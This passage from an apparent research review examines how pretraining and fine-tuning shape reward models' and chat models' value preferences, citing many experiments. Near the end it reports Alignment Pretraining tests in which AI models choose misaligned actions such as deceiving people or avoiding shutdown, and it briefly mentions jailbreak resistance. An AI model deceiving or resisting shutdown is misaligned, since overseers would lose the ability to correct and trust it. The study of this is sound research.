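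In a comparison of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of all 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest. The lowest was the Markdown marker for bold text, which Gemma often used to begin its answer, so one of the largest differences between the two models was in formatting.

The researchers then paired each of seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with each of three instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The range of sizes addresses one weakness of the reward-model sample, in which nearly all the Gemma models were large and all the Llama models were small. The 21 comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse ten models and one question. Since all ten models were instruction-tuned,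 the consistent result could also partly reflect how Meta and Google tuned them.

Christian and colleagues also report that the gap between the two words grows with model size, with one exception. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score can keep rising even when a model's answers barely change. Against the same Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.83 and then 1.29 with the largest. Since Llama's probability is fixed, larger Gemma models must give "Freedom" a lower probability. But if Llama gives the word a probability of 0.3, a fall in Gemma's probability from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 raises the score from 0.86 to 1.55, though Gemma would almost never give that answer in either case.

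Differences between tokenizers also complicate the comparison. Restricting it to shared tokens leaves out about a third of Llama's vocabulary and two thirds of Gemma's, and a word that is one token for one model may be several for the other. Llama's highest-scoring tokens include the fragments "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", which are probably the beginnings of "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Wisdom", and "Friend", which may be the beginning of "Friendship". "Harmony" and "Friendship" are communion words, so counting only whole tokens may understate how highly Llama scores communion words. The count also misses whatever Gemma writes after its bold marker. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that comparing across tokenizers requires care.

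### From single words to longer answers

People rarely ask a judge to score a single word. Christian and colleagues accept that short answers limit the questions one can study, but reply that their results hold across 54 wordings and that searches for longer answers show the same qualitative patterns. In their 2025 paper, they ran these searches by changing one token at a time to find sequences that a reward model scores very high or very low. The only reward model the paper names when describing the searches is the one built on Gemma 2 2B. It gave high scores to ungrammatical strings containing "LOVE" and "LIFE", which agrees with its one-word favourites. But results from a Gemma-based model alone can't show that Llama and Gemma differ on longer answers.

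Another experiment in the 2025 paper is more informative on this point, although it had a different purpose. Christian and colleagues had all ten reward models rank more than 7,000 topics, averaging about two words each, from a website where people vote on which of two things is better. Five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first. Two of the four Gemma reward models chose something else ("Compassion" and "Imagination"), so at least three of those five were built on Llama. The contrast between love and freedom therefore need not carry over to slightly longer answers, although the families may still differ further down the list.

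### Whether reward models favour their own lineage

Malik and colleagues used full-length answers to test whether reward models favour text from the model they were built on. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them, and averaged the inverse ranks (1 for first place, ½ for second and so on).

Some of the eight models write better answers than others, so a high average alone doesn't show that a reward model is biased towards the model it was built on. The researchers therefore compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true of Llama and Tulu. The effect remained when the researchers separated reward models by training labels. The labels also had an effect, since reward models trained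 on the Tulu preference data, which include answers written by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's answers more.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, so any difference between reward models built on these two must come from later tuning. Only the comparisons with Qwen involve different pretraining, and they also involve different tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

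The model a reward model is built on can matter a great deal in use, even when the pretraining is identical. Malik and colleagues used various reward models to train a Tulu chat model that began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Well-performing reward models built on Tulu and trained on suitable prompts raised its best score to between 59.5 and 60.7. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, despite scoring higher on the researchers' own benchmark.

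More recent reward models complicate the idea that reward models prefer their own lineage. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how typical an answer is of a language model by comparing the answer's log-probability under that model with its median log-probability under nine others. They divided each log-probability by the answer's length in bytes to make models with different tokenizers easier to compare. They correlated this measure with the rewards that five released reward models gave to 4,800 answers written by 24 language models.

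The average correlation, ignoring signs, was only about 0.1. Some individual correlations were larger, but they did not follow lineage.

| Reward model | Correlation with text typical of its own starting model | Correlation with text typical of Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |
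| Allen Institute, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | not measured | 0.18 |

All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, including the one built on DeBERTa, an older model from outside the Llama and Qwen families. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of the language models whose answers appear in their preference data. The correlations do not control for quality, so another possible explanation is that answers resembling Qwen2.5 7B's are better on average.

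These correlations do not directly contradict Malik and colleagues, who asked whether a reward model favours its own lineage more than other reward models do. The two larger Skywork models allow a similar comparison, because they share a training pipeline but were built on different models. For text typical of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.19 in the reward model built on Llama and 0.17 in the one built on Qwen. For text typical of Qwen3 8B, it was 0.08 in the Llama reward model and 0.06 in the Qwen one. The Llama reward model's correlation was slightly higher in both cases, but both gaps are within the margins of error, so this pair gives no clear sign that either reward model favours text typical of its own starting model.

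## Reward models trained on the same labels from different starting models

Released reward models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the starting model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B IT, and trained both on the same labels with the same settings. Different labels therefore could not explain any remaining difference in how the two reward models scored agency and communion words.

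### One training run, checkpoint by checkpoint

The researchers trained each of the main pair of reward models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, making two passes in batches of 16 for a total of 9,578 steps. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and had the copy score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the two models ranked the agency and communion words that appear in both vocabularies.

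At the first checkpoint, the Llama reward model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma one did. The gap narrowed over the first four checkpoints, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and was still there at the end.

The first checkpoint comes after 16,000 labelled pairs, so the size of the gap before that is unknown. The gap levelled off after roughly 50,000 pairs, before the models had seen every pair once, so the second pass through the same labels did little to close it.

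Between the first checkpoint and the last, the Gemma reward model raised agency words such as "choice" in its ranking and lowered communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama reward model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". Training on the labels moved the two rankings towards each other, as one would expect if the initial difference came from the starting models.

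The highest-ranked tokens show a different pattern. At the end of training, the Llama reward model's top five were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The Gemma model's were variants of "Wonder" and "sonder", then "Possibility". "Love" therefore ranked second for Llama and was missing from Gemma's top five, nearly the reverse of the contrast between the released models. The lasting gap is a difference in the typical ranks of two word lists, and it may not appear in the few answers that reinforcement learning would favour most.

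The same learning rate can also change one model more than another. By step 4,000, about 93% of token pairs were already in their final order for Gemma, compared with about 88% for Llama. Some of the remaining gap could reflect how well the shared settings suited each model.

### How many labels it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues also trained pairs of reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, Unified Feedback, which doesn't overlap with Skywork. The gap at the end of training was smaller with more labels, and the choice of collection made little difference. They conclude that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

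That threshold rests on one run, the only one with more than 100,000 pairs. Unified Feedback contains about 850,000, so much larger runs were possible. The larger runs also trained for more steps, because each run made two passes through its data. The smallest took about 1,600 steps and the largest about 13,000. The Skywork run suggests that extra steps on old labels don't help much, but it also levelled off after about 50,000 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit from going to 106,000. Unified Feedback may be more varied, or chance may have played a part, as each point on the curve seems to come from one run.

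In an exploratory extension, the researchers also trained reward models from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma did. On the Skywork labels, the gap between the Qwen and Llama reward models did not narrow during training and may have widened. It also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. The same labels that narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama did not do so for Qwen and Llama, so a number of labels that is enough for one pair of starting models is not enough for every pair.

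The other result is that Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between the released "love" and "freedom" models, even though the developer had trained both on more than 630,000 preferences. The developer's training method may itself preserve inherited preferences, because it uses a regulariser (an extra term in the loss) to protect the model's ability to generate text. The result therefore shows that a gap can survive 630,000 labels under this method, but it is weak evidence of what ordinary training on as many labels would do.

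Christian and colleagues describe the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable" and conclude that preference modelling cannot readily overcome such biases. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because more labels reduced the one difference they studied most closely, and their largest run was small by current standards. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs, about 245 times as many as that run. However, the Qwen result shows that adding general-purpose labels does not reliably correct the difference. None of these experiments used labels that directly compare agency with communion, which might close the gap with far fewer pairs.

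The training method may also have made the gap look more durable. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation in all their own runs, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to selected weight matrices. For a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix, a correction of the size they used is the product of a 3,000-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-3,000 matrix, so training adjusts 192,000 numbers instead of 9 million. This restricts how the model can change. Training every weight on the same labels, as is usual, might have removed more of the gap.

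These runs also cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of the tuning Meta and Google had already done. The case that pretraining shapes the verdicts still depends on the log-probabilities of the versions that were only pretrained.

### The same question in chat models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in chat models. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each of two preference datasets, using each of two training methods, for a total of eight runs. One dataset, UltraFeedback, has AI-written labels that emphasise truthfulness and following instructions. The other, from Anthropic, has human labels that emphasise helpfulness and harmlessness.

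The test came from a psychological study of politeness. Someone bakes a cake, an expert privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices to get three weights: one for conveying the true opinion, one for making the listener feel good, and one for appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

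Both the labels and the starting model affected these weights. Models trained on UltraFeedback gave more weight to conveying the true opinion, and models trained on Anthropic's data gave more to the listener's feelings. But Qwen gave more weight to the true opinion than Llama did with either dataset and either method. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and Qwen's and Llama's weights did not converge after that.

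The one exception involved a fourth number in the formula, which describes the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. With reinforcement learning, all four runs ended at about 0.7. With direct preference optimisation, Qwen moved close to 1, the most honest setting, while Llama stayed more balanced. The reinforcement learning runs may have ended close together because they all took their rewards from the same existing reward model, which was built on Llama 3 8B.

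These results make it less likely that the pattern in Christian and colleagues' runs occurs only with single-word answers or low-rank training. However, they have the same weakness as those runs when used as evidence about pretraining, because Qwen and Llama had both been instruction-tuned. Murthy and colleagues also trained every model on the preferred answers before the main stage, which may have reduced the differences between the models.

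### Separating pretraining from later tuning

Malik and colleagues measured accuracy instead of values, but their experiments come closer to the two-by-two design that the question calls for. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on each of two label collections: the Tulu collection, labelled by GPT-4o, and Skywork. These are the scores of the best run for each combination on two parts of their benchmark:

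| Starting model | Safety, Tulu labels | Safety, Skywork labels | Factuality, Tulu labels | Factuality, Skywork labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 83.6 | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.7 | 92.0 | 75.4 | 62.5 |

For safety, changing the starting model makes a difference of about 8 points under either label set, and changing the labels makes a difference of about 5. The starting model accounts for 72% of the variance, using the same calculation as for the invented judges A and B. For factuality, it accounts for only 12% of the variance across the same four reward models, and the labels account for most of the rest.

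The 72% is not the share that comes from pretraining. Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from the purely pretrained versions of Llama and Qwen, using both label collections together, about 350,000 pairs. The table shows the Qwen reward model's lead over the Llama one, in points. "Ties" covers questions with several equally good answers, and "focus" covers spotting answers that stray from the question.

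| Part of the benchmark | Qwen's lead, pretrained versions | Qwen's lead, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six parts | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Maths | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Ties | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Safety | 0.4 | −9.8 |
| Focus | −2.4 | −9.3 |

Llama's advantage in safety almost disappears when training starts from the pretrained versions. It seems to come from Meta's later tuning, or from how that tuning interacts with the labels, and hardly at all from pretraining. But in maths, most of Qwen's advantage is already present in the pretrained versions. Neither result is visible in the overall averages.

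The exact figures are uncertain because each is the best result from several runs, and the maths part has only 183 questions, so a lead of 7.1 points is 13 answers. The contrast in safety is firmer because that part has 450 questions. Still, the comparison shows that a large difference between two instruction-tuned models can be almost absent from their pretrained versions, which is a warning for studies of values that use only instruction-tuned models.

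Differences in accuracy can also persist with far more labels. Liu and colleagues used the same 26 million preference pairs to train Skywork-Reward-V2 models from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the Llama model scored 5.7 points higher overall and 16 points higher at checking whether answers followed precise instructions. But the versions built on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B scored 74.7 and 75.5, and did almost equally well on precise instructions, so the gap isn't a consistent difference between the two families.

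### Forty starting models and one small dataset

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of starting models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Reward models built on Llama 3 made up half of the top 30 on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, and the researchers wanted to know whether Llama 3 was a good default. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using one small dataset, HelpSteer2. Unlike Christian and colleagues, they tuned the learning rate separately for each model.

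Replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models beat their Llama counterparts most consistently. Every reward model got 90 to 95% of the easy chat comparisons right, so those comparisons contributed little to the differences.

Tuning after pretraining made at least as much difference as changing the model family. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B with only pretraining scored 72.9. The one built on the same model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, scored 84.2, an improvement of 15.5%. Most of the gain came from safety and from hard chat comparisons, with accuracy on hard chat rising from 53.7% to 70.8%. Much of the 14% gain from changing the starting model could therefore come from how developers tuned their chat models.

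More tuning did not always help. The score of 84.2 came from starting with the first of three Tulu 3 checkpoints. The score fell to 81.6 with the second checkpoint, which had also been trained on preference labels, and to 80.2 with the third, which had then gone through reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found no such drop with the same three checkpoints, but they trained their reward models on many more labels, some of which the later checkpoints had already seen. The results may differ because a reward model trained on a small dataset has less opportunity to relearn what an earlier stage removed.

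Ahrabian and colleagues also tried to estimate what text each model had seen in pretraining, which most developers keep secret. They took a million documents, split equally among code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. For each document, they measured the average log-probability a model gave to the first 2,048 tokens, and treated a high value as a sign that the model had trained on it. Successive generations of Qwen had the most similar profiles, which suggests that their pretraining data overlap heavily.

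These profiles helped predict how good a reward model each starting model would make. A formula based on four benchmark scores and the number of parameters had an average error of 3.2%. Adding the five average log-probabilities reduced the error to 1.7%.

This is an interesting lead, but the profiles are a poor record of the pretraining data. A capable model can predict a document well without having trained on it, and averages per token are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. Even Crystal, an open model trained on each of these documents exactly once, gave higher scores to some categories than to others. The researchers also reused one profile for several members of a family when those models had trained on the same amount of data, so the formula's predictions may partly reflect which family a model belongs to. And with only 40 reward models to predict, adding five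 numbers to the formula can reduce its error even if those numbers are unrelated to the corpus.

### Five pretraining runs that differ only in seed

In their 2023 T5 experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues did the pretraining themselves, which avoids the problem of later tuning. The copies at each size differed only in their seed, so the experiment isolates randomness in pretraining and can't show how a different corpus would change a judge.

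The researchers trained reward models on two sets of human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for helpful dialogue. Accuracy on held-out labels barely varied between models on either set. For dialogue, the 25 largest reward models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The table shows how often two reward models, each choosing the best of 16 answers, chose the same one.

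| Reward model size | Summaries, same pretraining run | Summaries, different runs | Dialogue, same pretraining run | Dialogue, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time in every case. But the effect of the pretraining seed shrinks as models get larger. For dialogue, sharing a pretraining run raises agreement by 21 points in the smallest models and 11 points in the largest, mainly because larger models that share a run agree less with each other. The trend may not continue, but it is a reason for caution in applying these figures to reward models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

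Disagreement about the best answer would matter little if the rival choices were equally good, so the researchers also checked how other reward models scored each choice. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the pick 1.96 points higher, and those from other runs scored it 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared when the scoring model came from a different pretraining run, and roughly half of that quarter remained when it came from the same run.

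Averaging several reward models should cancel out such peculiarities, provided the models don't share them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by choosing summaries with either a single reward model or an ensemble of five. They then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same summariser. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members came from different runs raised it to 90.0%. On dialogue, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The larger reward model had learned from the same labels and might share the ensembles' errors, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a prompted judge, Google's PaLM 2. The ensemble from different pretraining runs still did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly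 on dialogue.

Even the more varied ensembles kept shared tendencies besides the habit of writing lists. When the researchers used one of these ensembles to train a summariser by reinforcement learning, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Each member of the ensemble had much the same effect when used alone. The labels slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training magnified both preferences.

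There seems to be no published replication with current reward models. The closest work is *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, whose ten Gemma reward models differ only in the randomness of fine-tuning. A true replication requires several complete pretraining runs, which are expensive for large models. Repeating the experiment at a small scale would be much cheaper, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, and the small PolyPythias models could serve the same purpose.

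## Experiments that vary pretraining and fine-tuning data in general language models

Prompted judges are general chat models, so experiments on such models provide evidence about them, though only indirect evidence. A tendency that pretraining leaves in a model's answers may also affect its verdicts, but none of these studies tested verdicts. Their advantage is control over the training data, including the pretraining text in a few cases.

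### Swapping instruction data between two models

The seed comparison in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* prepared for a larger experiment, which the researchers call cross-tuning. They took two pretrained models, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that developers had originally used on them, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. In a two-by-two design, they tuned each model separately on each dataset with three random seeds, producing twelve models.

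The researchers tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists have found in people. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version that invites the bias. In the anchoring test, the researchers asked what share of resources to allocate to a project, either directly or after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model is biased in the same direction as people.

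A model's 32 scores, written as a list, are its bias vector. The vector places the model at a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. To compare ways of grouping these points, the researchers used the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. Its silhouette is

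(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over all the models. The score is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if a model is hardly closer to its own group than to the other one.

Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. Random groupings averaged 0.014. A clustering algorithm that searched for two groups, with no information about the models' training, also scored 0.104.

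The pretrained model scored clearly higher in this comparison, but both scores were close to zero. Two models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for two with different pretraining, so shared pretraining brought models about 11% closer. Shared instruction data brought them about 4% closer.

Splitting the variance of the twelve models' published scores, as for the invented judges A and B, attributes about 56% to the random seed, 20% to the pretrained model, 13% to the instruction data and 11% to particular combinations of the two. With only three runs per combination, seed noise alone would give each of the last three about 7%. After allowing for that, the pretrained model accounts for roughly twice as much of the variance as the instruction data. The researchers' conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases therefore holds only relative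 to the instruction data.

The balance also varies by bias. The table shows average scores for the framing effect (choosing differently when the same facts are reworded) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains).

| Bias and pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect, OLMo | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Framing effect, T5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion, OLMo | 0.19 | −0.09 |
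| Loss aversion, T5 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect follows the pretrained model almost entirely, and loss aversion follows the instruction data.

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their corpora. T5 is larger, and it has separate components for reading a question and writing the answer, while OLMo does both with one. To partly address this, the researchers tested six models that other developers had made by tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike in size and design. The tuning data was either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the six by pretrained model scored 0.096, while grouping them by instruction data scored 0.014. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best split would come up by chance one time in ten.

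That replication used a longer vector that had a separate score for each test scenario. With the same kind of vector, the original twelve models scored 0.066 when grouped by pretrained model and 0.034 when grouped by instruction data, a narrower gap than in the headline figures.

The instruction data could also have had a larger share of the influence if the datasets had differed more or the tuning had been heavier. Tulu-2 includes samples from both Flan and ShareGPT, so the instruction datasets partly overlapped in both experiments. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used low-rank adaptation for their own twelve models.

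### Weak labels and weak learning

Cross-tuning involved no preference labels, but Murthy and colleagues used them in their cake experiment. Qwen and Llama still balanced honesty and kindness differently from each other, whichever labels they were trained on. One of the experiment's three wordings is close to judging because the model acts as an outside observer and predicts what the expert would say. The researchers say this wording simulates an AI judge, but they averaged the training results over all three wordings, so how training affected the judge-like version alone is unknown.

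They also tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the results suggest that instructions can change this balance a great deal. Telling these models to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, generally shifted their choices more than the same instructions shifted people's. A difference between two judges under one prompt may therefore shrink or grow under another.

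In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that, unlike those Murthy and colleagues used, had only been pretrained. They tracked the stances in the models' answers through instruction tuning and then preference training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

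Instruction tuning quickly moved the models towards the stances in the data. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chat model, 72% of the sampled examples on these topics were neutral. In Alpaca, which is machine-written, 67% were supportive. On immigration, tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38 within the first tenth of training. Tuning the same model on Alpaca raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by only 0.01.

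These results seem to conflict with the cross-tuning results, in which the instruction data had the smaller effect. One possible reason is that a model can copy a stance on immigration from examples that express it, whereas few instruction examples demonstrate a framing effect. Bhatia and colleagues also did not measure how much pretraining contributes to a model's stance.

For the next stage, they trained on UltraFeedback and Anthropic's preference data using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the original model. They conclude that this stage rarely changes the stances set by instruction tuning, but their figures are less uniform. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with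 SimPO. The PPO and SimPO increases are larger than the change Alpaca produced on immigration.

When preference training leaves a model's stance unchanged, it may be because the labels contain little information about stances or because the training method makes little use of that information. Bhatia and colleagues found signs of the first problem. The preferred and rejected answers in both collections usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style, tone or length.

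To separate the two explanations, they built a dataset with strong labels. For each of 9,453 prompts, another language model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. The supportive answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other.

The same pairs had very different effects under the three methods. When the labels favoured support, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not change it. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO lowered the probability of a supportive answer by 0.02.

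So DPO can teach stances if the labels contain them, which makes weak labels a good explanation for its small effect with ordinary data. PPO had little effect even with strong labels, so its learning was weak. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But DPO's loss is derived from the same penalised objective, so having a penalty cannot by itself explain why the two methods differ. The strength of the penalty might explain the difference, or the reward model that guided PPO may have learned the stances badly.

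### When balanced labels leave a preference in place

A preference can also survive labels that are clear but evenly split. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans. They fine-tuned eleven copies of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures to see what it took to bring it back to an even split.

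Further fine-tuning on example answers restored balance from every starting point, as long as the new mixture was roughly balanced. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it had started. To bring an extreme copy back to the middle, DPO needed a clear majority of labels favouring the other party. Some training sequences that included another reinforcement learning method could not restore balance with any mixture.

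The formula for KL-regularised training suggests why DPO behaves this way. If the labels on a question split evenly, the Bradley–Terry rule gives both answers the same reward, and the optimal model then keeps its original probabilities. A model that began by choosing one answer 90% of the time would continue to do so. If it were instead trained to imitate an evenly split set of example answers, it would choose that answer 50% of the time.

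An ordinary reward model would respond differently to the same labels. In the earlier toy example, evenly split labels on warmth removed the inherited preference, because the reward alone had to reproduce the even split. With DPO, only the log ratio between the new model and the old one has to reproduce it, so a chat model can keep its inherited preference. A prompted judge might therefore keep a preference that a reward model trained on the same labels would lose. The results from Liu and colleagues fit this account, but the preferences in their experiments were planted by fine-tuning, and preferences from pretraining may be easier or harder to remove.

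Liu and colleagues also found that preferences can pass between models through data that never mention those preferences. They had copies of Llama with opposite leanings each answer 5,000 questions from a test of maths, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' opinions on the survey questions leaned towards those of the model that supplied the answers.

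This gives some reason to suspect that AI-generated labels, such as the GPT-4o labels Malik and colleagues used, pass on more than the judgements they record. But the parallel is loose, because the smaller models learned by imitating whole answers rather than from comparisons.

### Changing the pretraining text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, altered the pretraining text of small models with 124 million parameters. In their most successful method, they used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity and put a marker before each one to show whether it was acceptable. The model still learned from offensive sentences, but associated them with the other marker. When it wrote text after the "acceptable" marker, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

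Using markers throughout training also worked better than adding them late. In a similar experiment on leaks of personal information, the leak score was 0.0013 with markers from the start and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half of training. Korbak and colleagues scored text that the models wrote and compared different points in training for introducing feedback. They did not test whether the effect survived a later round of preference training.

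Tice, Radmard and colleagues did test this with much larger models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model had an ordinary web corpus, and another the same corpus with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

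Each test question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as deceiving someone or avoiding shutdown. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in one group of questions, but wrote none for a second group. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
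|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test, because a model could do well in the first by recalling similar situations. Documents about good behaviour had a large effect in both columns, but documents about bad behaviour had no effect on the questions without matching documents.

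All four models then received identical training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Even after this shared preference training, the model pretrained on good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the first group of questions were 9% and 34%.

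The effect of the bad examples reversed after the later training, when the model pretrained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model pretrained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Because later training can remove or reverse a pretrained model's tendencies, measurements on the pretrained model alone are a poor guide to the finished one.

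The preference pairs were also a weak test of whether labels could close the gap. About 26,000 of them concerned safety, and most of the safety data dealt with misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content. Little of it covered deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, so the gap remained after training on labels that mostly concerned other behaviour. Labels that addressed the tested behaviour directly might have closed it. Each model also came from a single pretraining run, although a gap of 25 points seems too large to come from the choice of random seed.

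Tice and colleagues have released these models, which would suit a direct test of judges because they share an architecture and differ mainly in one kind of training text. A researcher could train a reward model from each on the same labels, then check whether the one whose starting model was trained on text about well-behaved AI gives higher scores to answers in which an assistant accepts being shut down.

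### Early and late changes to the corpus

Researchers still disagree about how early the text has to appear. Tice and colleagues trained another version of their model, adding the documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of pretraining. After later training, it chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining (13.2%).

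Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that adding short first-person reflections only in the final stage of pretraining was not enough. The reflections, inserted into about 10% of the pretraining documents, assessed the preceding text according to a written set of values. Some models had them throughout pretraining, some only in the final stage, and some not at all. All the models then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 example conversations, written in the same reflective voice.

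On moral dilemmas not covered in training, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout chose the risky action 19 points less often than the model with them only at the end. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the models with late or no reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding reflections only at the end worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

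The two studies may disagree because they used different material. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations much like those in the test questions, so a model could benefit from having been trained on them recently. Minder and colleagues tested whether general values carried over to unfamiliar situations. The advantage of early insertion was only about 4 points in their smaller model, which had 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much pretraining text, so it may also depend on scale.

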